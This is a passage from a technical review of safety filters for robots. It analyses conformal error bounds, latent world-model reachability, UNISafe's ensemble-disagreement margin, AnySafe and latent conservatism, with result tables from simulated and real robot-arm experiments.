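The results of the shifted test appear only as plots. The filter and training bonus together consistently achieved high return with few violations. CPO and Sauté RL also had few violations but earned less reward, and the remaining algorithms were inconsistent. The filter and the bonus each did well alone, though less reliably than together.

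The appendices give exact figures for the training range of physics. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation. Where the filter is on, it uses ten candidate actions. The last column shows the percentage of steps at which the filter had to check candidates, measured separately with RCPO as the underlying algorithm.

| Robot and task | RCPO | RCPO, bonus and filter | PPO-Lag | PPO-Lag, bonus only | PPO-Lag, bonus and filter | Filter triggered |
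|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.86 | 15.5 |
| Point, button | 1.69 | 1.98 | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.87 | 29.1 |
| Point, push | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 7.5 |
| Point, circle | 2.47 | 2.16 | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.42 | 7.3 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 1.84 | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.79 | 18.1 |
| Car, button | 1.89 | 1.92 | 3.58 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 27.5 |
| Car, push | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 25.7 |
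| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.44 | 2.57 | 1.74 | 1.01 | 7.3 |

With RCPO, the new method reduced violations in four of the eight cases and increased them in the other four. The average fell only from 1.70% to 1.64%. This is a decent result for a method that has to infer the physics, but much weaker than the significant reduction the paper claims.

With PPO-Lag, average violations fell from 3.9% to 2.3%, mostly because the baseline did very badly in the Point robot's circle task. The training bonus alone gave the same average, so the filter added nothing overall under familiar physics. Returns changed little in most cases. For example, the Point robot's return in the goal task with PPO-Lag was 18.2 without the new method and 18.4 with it. The circle task was an exception, with the return falling from 30.9 to 27.3.

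Judging by the plots, the filter may be more useful under unfamiliar physics. Kwon and colleagues also found that, in 200 episodes with physics outside the training range, the function encoder predicted the next state about as well as two networks that received the true parameters. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 14 changing parameters, the full method had a better trade-off between speed limit violations and reward than RCPO with the true parameters, both in training and under shift. With the filter, episodes on the navigation tasks took 5% to 45% longer to run than with RCPO alone.

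The shifted test doesn't show whether the adaptive margin was responsible for the results. The physics and the number of hazards changed together in three of the four tasks, and there was no comparison with a fixed Γ. The physics also stayed constant within each episode, so the test did not include the mid-run changes the adaptive rule was designed for. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the filter spends the first 100 steps of each episode collecting errors before it starts using the conformal bound. Those steps come immediately after the physics changes, when the old forecasts are least reliable.

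### When no candidate passes

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ is the share of steps at which no action passes the filter. If some action always passes, a violation requires a missed forecast, which has probability δ. If none passes, the proof assumes the worst, a certain violation.

With δ = 0.02, the limit is 2% if ε̄ is zero, 11.8% if ε̄ is 10%, and 51% if ε̄ is 50%. The theorem establishes only that some ε̄ between 0 and 1 satisfies the formula. At ε̄ = 1 the limit is 100%, which holds for any policy. Kwon and colleagues concede that guaranteeing ε̄ = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics, and they don't report how often all the candidates failed.

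A violation should be impossible when the filter isn't triggered, so all violations should fall within the 7% to 29% of steps that the table lists as triggering it. For the Car robot's goal task with RCPO, 1.84% of all steps were violations and 18.1% triggered the filter, so about one triggered step in ten ended in a violation. If the two measurements are comparable, this rate ranges from 3% to 30% across the eight cases, always above the theorem's 2% limit for when a safe action is available. Either there was often no candidate action that passed the filter's check, or prediction errors exceeded the error bound too often. Part of the explanation may be that a robot already inside a hazard needs several steps to get out, and no candidate can pass until then.

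In the same task, violations rose from 1.84% with 10 candidates to 2.65% with 50, even though drawing more candidates should make it easier to find a safe one. Kwon and colleagues found no consistent pattern elsewhere. They attribute this to randomness in the sampling and to large prediction errors, which can give an unsafe action a good score. All the candidates also come from the same policy, so if it gives driving forward a high probability, most of them will drive forward.

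The δ in the theorem is uncertain. The 2025 version argued that errors within an episode are exchangeable because the physics is fixed. Fixed physics doesn't make them exchangeable, since each state depends on the one before it and the robot's errors may be larger in a tight corner than in the open. The 2026 revision instead assumes that the adaptive rule keeps the miss rate close to δ. This is reasonable over a long run, but the proof applies the 2% miss rate to each individual step, including those where the filter chose an action because the forecast for it looked good.

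*When World Models Lie* (2026) avoids infinite bounds by capping the adaptive bound at a ceiling calculated from the errors in complete calibration runs. According to its theorem, with high probability, the share of steps with a miss in a new run is at most the target rate plus two allowances, one for steps whose errors exceed the ceiling and one for the time the rule needs to adapt. With a 2% target and Gibbs and Candès' step size, the adaptation allowance alone is almost 20 percentage points in a run of 1,000 steps. The theorem also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, so it does not cover a robot whose physics lies outside the range used for calibration.

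## Margins learned from camera images: robot manipulation with world models

The filters in the previous section calculate their margin from the positions of the robot and the hazards. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has only its cameras and joint sensors. Nobody can write a formula for the distance to a spill, but a person can easily label images by whether they show sweets on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses labels of this kind to learn a margin function and a safety value.

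### A margin function inside a world model

The method relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot's sensors will show after an action. Its encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state, written z. Its transition model takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state. Both learn from recordings of a moving robot, and nobody has to mark where the objects are. A computer can feed each prediction back into the transition model to simulate a long series of actions without moving the robot, which researchers call imagination.

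The margin function ℓ(z) is a small classifier that reads the latent state. For each labelled image, training applies a penalty of

- max(0, m − ℓ(z)) if the image shows a safe state
- max(0, m + ℓ(z)) if it shows a failure

where m is a fixed positive number. The penalties vanish only if safe images score at least m and failures score −m or lower. This stops the classifier from giving every image a score of zero.

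Nakamura and colleagues then solve the discounted safety Bellman equation using the world model instead of a simulator. The solution gives each latent state a safety value. As in the earlier reachability filters, a backup policy takes over when the value of the predicted next state is at or below a threshold (0.3 on the real arm).

In one simulated task, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, the classifier flagged nothing until step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 starts, a red block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it. SQRL, which instead estimates the probability of failure, reduced the rate to 22% at its stricter setting but left 70% of runs unfinished.

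### Skittles and M&M's

For the real arm, the team recorded 1,300 sequences with a red bag of Skittles, 150 of which were demonstrations that spilled sweets. To get a task policy that would spill often, they trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing fell out. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out.

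Next they changed the conditions and replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill. The filter still prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and whose contents differ in weight. With the Classic bag, it intervened too late.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder, pretrained on other images, recognised the new bags as similar, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the margin held when the bag's appearance changed but failed when its dynamics did. Replaying a single movement is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

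### An imagined return to safety

Seo and colleagues describe a more dangerous error. In situations missing from its training data, a world model may predict that the danger disappears. In their example, a simulated car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, and the car never enters the rectangle in the training recordings. When the world model simulates driving into the rectangle, the next predicted image shows the car somewhere else, in a safe place, because the model has only learned to produce latent states like those in its recordings.

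Suppose the car's margin falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then 0.2 as it approaches an unsafe region, and would be −1 inside it. If the model wrongly predicts that the car jumps to a safe place with a margin of 0.9, the lowest predicted margin is 0.2. The filter then uses 0.2 instead of the true value of −1 and lets the car drive on.

The predicted state looks familiar, so checking its familiarity doesn't solve this problem. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter based on that check detected only 56% of unsafe states, while one that checked the combination of current state and action detected 87%.

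### UNISafe: disagreement as a second margin

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, also checks the step that leads to a prediction. It uses an ensemble of extra networks, ten for the car and five for the robot arm, each trained to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks start from different random weights but learn from the same recordings, so their predictions tend to be similar where recordings are plentiful and to differ where there are few or none.

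Some outcomes remain uncertain however much data there is. A nudged block may fall to the left or the right, and a thousand recorded nudges would not make the next one predictable. If the filter treated this randomness as a sign of an unknown hazard, it would block ordinary contact with the blocks. UNISafe therefore tries to isolate epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from missing data. Each network predicts a mean and a spread, and the disagreement is

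u = H(all predictions combined) − average of H(each prediction)

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If every network gives the same wide distribution, combining the distributions changes nothing and u is zero. If each network gives a narrow distribution in a different place, the combination is much wider than any one of them and u is large.

Suppose two networks predict block positions 4 cm apart. If both predictions have a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If both have a standard deviation of 4 cm, the predictions mostly overlap and u is 0.12. A measure that used only the two predicted positions would give the same result in both cases.

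UNISafe combines the two margins by taking the smaller one:

combined margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. If ℓ(z) is 0.9, ε is 0.5, κ is 1 and u is 0.8, the combined margin is min{0.9, −0.3} = −0.3, so the state counts as a failure even though the classifier rates it as safe.

The researchers then solve the safety equation with the combined margin, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer escape unfamiliar territory. In the purple rectangle example, if the networks disagree about the step that produces the imagined jump, that step has a negative margin. The jump then no longer makes the drive look safe, because the value is the lowest margin along the way.

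Seo and colleagues also describe a version that halts the robot if even the backup action produces too much disagreement. When they changed the colour of a block in a Jenga tower, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the robot carried on, but larger changes to the scene made it stop.

### Calibrated on familiar data only

The researchers set the threshold ε using conformal prediction on recordings held back from training. For a simulated block task, they took 100 recordings, found the level of disagreement that 95% of the steps in each recording stay below, and set ε to the 96th smallest of these levels. A new recording from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of having disagreement at or below ε in at least 95% of its steps.

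This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions. It does not limit how many unfamiliar hazards the filter misses, because the researchers have no examples of those to calibrate with. If all the networks agree on a wrong prediction, u stays below ε and the guarantee still holds. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the filter as a whole.

The simulated car experiment shows how much the results can depend on ε. The car's dynamics are known exactly, so the researchers could compare the filter's output with the correct answer at every point on a grid of states. The training data again excluded the failure region.

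| Threshold | Share of unsafe states detected | Share of safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below calibrated | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Calibrated | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 above calibrated | 0.43 | 0.98 |

Calibration produced a good threshold here, but a slightly looser one would have missed more than half of the unsafe states. The false alarms on familiar data don't predict such a drop in detection. On a real robot, nobody could fill in the middle column in advance.

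The uncertainty margin matters most when the training data are sparse. In another car test, the data consisted of 1,000 expert drives that avoided danger, plus a varying number of random drives. With 50 random drives, the average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 0.84 for the ordinary latent filter and 0.93 for UNISafe. With 500, both reached 0.97.

### Pulling a block from a stack

In the block task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of successes and failures. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starts.

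| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder measure uses only the distance between the networks' mean predictions. It had the fewest failures, although the paper reports the lowest rate for the full measure. But it also left far more runs unfinished. Among runs that ended in success or failure, 25% failed with the cruder measure and 22% with the full one, so the cruder measure's lower overall failure rate seems to come from its unfinished runs.

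A harder version of the task varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The arm failed in 52% of runs without a filter, 49% with the ordinary filter and 22% with UNISafe, which left 14% unfinished. With a different task policy, trained to imitate successful runs, the arm failed in 58% of runs without a filter, 62% with the ordinary filter and 31% with UNISafe, which left another 31% unfinished. The paper doesn't state whether the world model's training included such blocks, so the size of the shift is unclear.

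Seo and colleagues also tried subtracting the disagreement from the reward while training a task policy, which is similar to SPiDR's penalty on cost. The policy failed in 63% of runs on the normal task and 95% on the harder one. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%. They report results for only one penalty weight, so a heavier penalty might have done better.

### Fifty collapsing Jenga towers

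A real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data had 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter, compared with 8% with UNISafe. The researchers had raised the ordinary filter's intervention threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 to give it a better chance.

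This is the strongest result for UNISafe, but the test is narrow. A replayed sequence doesn't adapt when the filter intervenes, so the test measures whether the tower stays up, but not whether the arm can still complete its move. The blocks were also arranged as in training, apart from small differences in position.

### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

UNISafe depends on the networks disagreeing when the world model is wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated control tasks, with five networks and the same general type of world model. When imagined runs started from unfamiliar states and continued for 50 steps, the predictions drifted back towards familiar latent states. The networks' disagreement shrank even though the predicted movements remained far from the true ones.

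Disagreement was still a reliable measure of uncertainty at a single step. A sudden jump, as in the purple rectangle, should therefore raise an alarm, but a slow drift could go undetected if no single step crosses the threshold. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift comes partly from inspecting plots. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) compares 17 measures of a world model's uncertainty and reports a similar weakness. When the environment changed, these measures hardly moved or moved in the wrong direction.

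*When World Models Lie* describes a case similar to the wet-road example. A simulated car enters a slippery patch where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks was no higher inside the patch than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The images and steering commands were familiar, and only the commands' effect had changed. The networks had all learned the old effect, so they made similar predictions.

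The paper's own filter measures prediction error as the distance between each predicted latent state and the encoding of the camera image that follows. The adaptive conformal rule turns recent errors into a radius. The filter then searches for the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of the next prediction. If the predicted state has a value of 0.4 but another state within the radius has −0.1, the filter intervenes. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the car steered away in time.

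In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under familiar conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures. The researchers then gave the world model delayed images or changed the length of its time steps. Under these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. The new filter completed the task most often.

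In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The team replayed good and bad throws in 480 runs with four filters. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the misses, because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. When the world model received images ten steps (about two thirds of a second) old, the best competing filter prevented half as many misses as the new one. In one run that the paper examines closely, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold despite a large prediction error.

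Like the other adaptive filters, the new one can respond only after it observes an error, which may be too late. The search also makes the new filter slower, at 40 milliseconds per step compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters, but this is still fast enough for the arm's 15 actions per second.

### Bad luck under familiar conditions

UNISafe focuses on epistemic uncertainty, so it leaves out the risk from chance outcomes, whose probabilities the robot's model may predict accurately. If a push leads equally often to a state with a value of 0.8 and one with −0.4, the average is 0.2 and the push looks safe. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) give the example of sliding a fried egg from a spatula. The egg may land the right way up or flip over, depending on oil that the camera can't see.

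The filter plans for the worst plausible next state instead of the average one. Held-out recordings determine how far that state may differ from the world model's prediction. A second check rules out latent states unlike any in the recordings, since impossible outcomes might otherwise lead the filter to reject safe actions.

On a simulated car that random disturbances pushed by up to 0.3 m/s, the failure rate was 21.8% with an ordinary latent filter and 2.1% with the new one. Drawing ten predictions at random and planning for the worst gave a failure rate of 3.4%, but wrongly flagged 16% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 2% for the new filter. On a real arm, failures fell from 44% to 13%. The calibration recordings contain the same kinds of disturbance as the training data, so the method protects against unfavorable disturbances of those kinds but offers no assurance about new dynamics.

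### Choosing the failure set with a picture

A user may also want to change what counts as a failure. An arm that sweeps sweets across a table might have to keep them out of one corner today and another tomorrow. A fixed classifier would have to be retrained for each change. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply a picture of the unwanted outcome.

AnySafe encodes the user's image of a failure and measures the similarity between this encoding and the robot's current latent state. The margin is the negative of this similarity, and a state counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a calibrated threshold. While learning the safety value, AnySafe draws images from the training recordings and treats each as a possible failure, so it has trained on many failure sets before the user chooses one.

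Agrawal and colleagues found that comparing raw latent states worked poorly, so they trained a small extra network to make similarity reflect the positions of objects. On a simulated car, the filter missed 48% of unsafe states without this network and 8% with it. The complete filter kept the car safe in 92% of 250 starts, compared with 91% for a filter trained for one fixed failure set.

The user can also control the size of the buffer. When the researchers calibrated the threshold for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. A margin learned from images can therefore correspond to a physical distance, but here that required position labels for both training and calibration.

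AnySafe tested its filter on the real arm by replaying 30 sweeping movements aimed at different forbidden areas, and the sweets came too close to those areas less than 2% of the time. Three separate filters for fixed areas did worse, because a forbidden area could lie between the ones they had learned. AnySafe's filter can handle a hazard that moves, provided someone notices the change and supplies a new picture. That picture must resemble the images the world model was trained on, and the objects must still move as they did in training.

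### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent state

Every filter in this section depends on what information the encoder keeps. If the encoder drops an obstacle, a safe scene and a dangerous one can have the same latent state, and the filter must then allow both or refuse both. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how often this happens.

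Mootz and colleagues divide recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a hazardous one. If four of ten safe steps share a cell with a hazardous step, the overlap is 40%. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those four safe steps to block the hazardous ones. A trained classifier can separate steps within a cell, unless their latent states and actions are the same.

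The test used a simulated maze with a ball and one randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. The first design trained a classifier on an unchanged world model, the second added the safety labels to the world model's own training, and the third trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. For each design, the researchers set the filter to accept 2% of hazards. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

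| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model's own training | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters came close to their target, accepting between 1.8% and 2.1% of hazards overall. But the first one accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Its overall rate was still low because it could recognise most wall hazards from the ball's position and speed, so anyone who checked only the calibrated error rate would have concluded that the filter worked.

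With the separate encoder, the ball reached its goal as often as with no filter (72%). Wall contacts fell from 37% to 6% of runs, and block contacts from 11% to 1%.

An ensemble that reads the same latent states would probably not help with the missing block, since its networks can't disagree about something absent from their input. UNISafe may be less exposed to this problem than the first two designs because its world model also learns to reconstruct the camera image, which encourages the encoder to keep information about visible objects. The world model in the maze experiment learned mainly to predict its own next latent state. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, and have not yet tried the comparison on a real robot.
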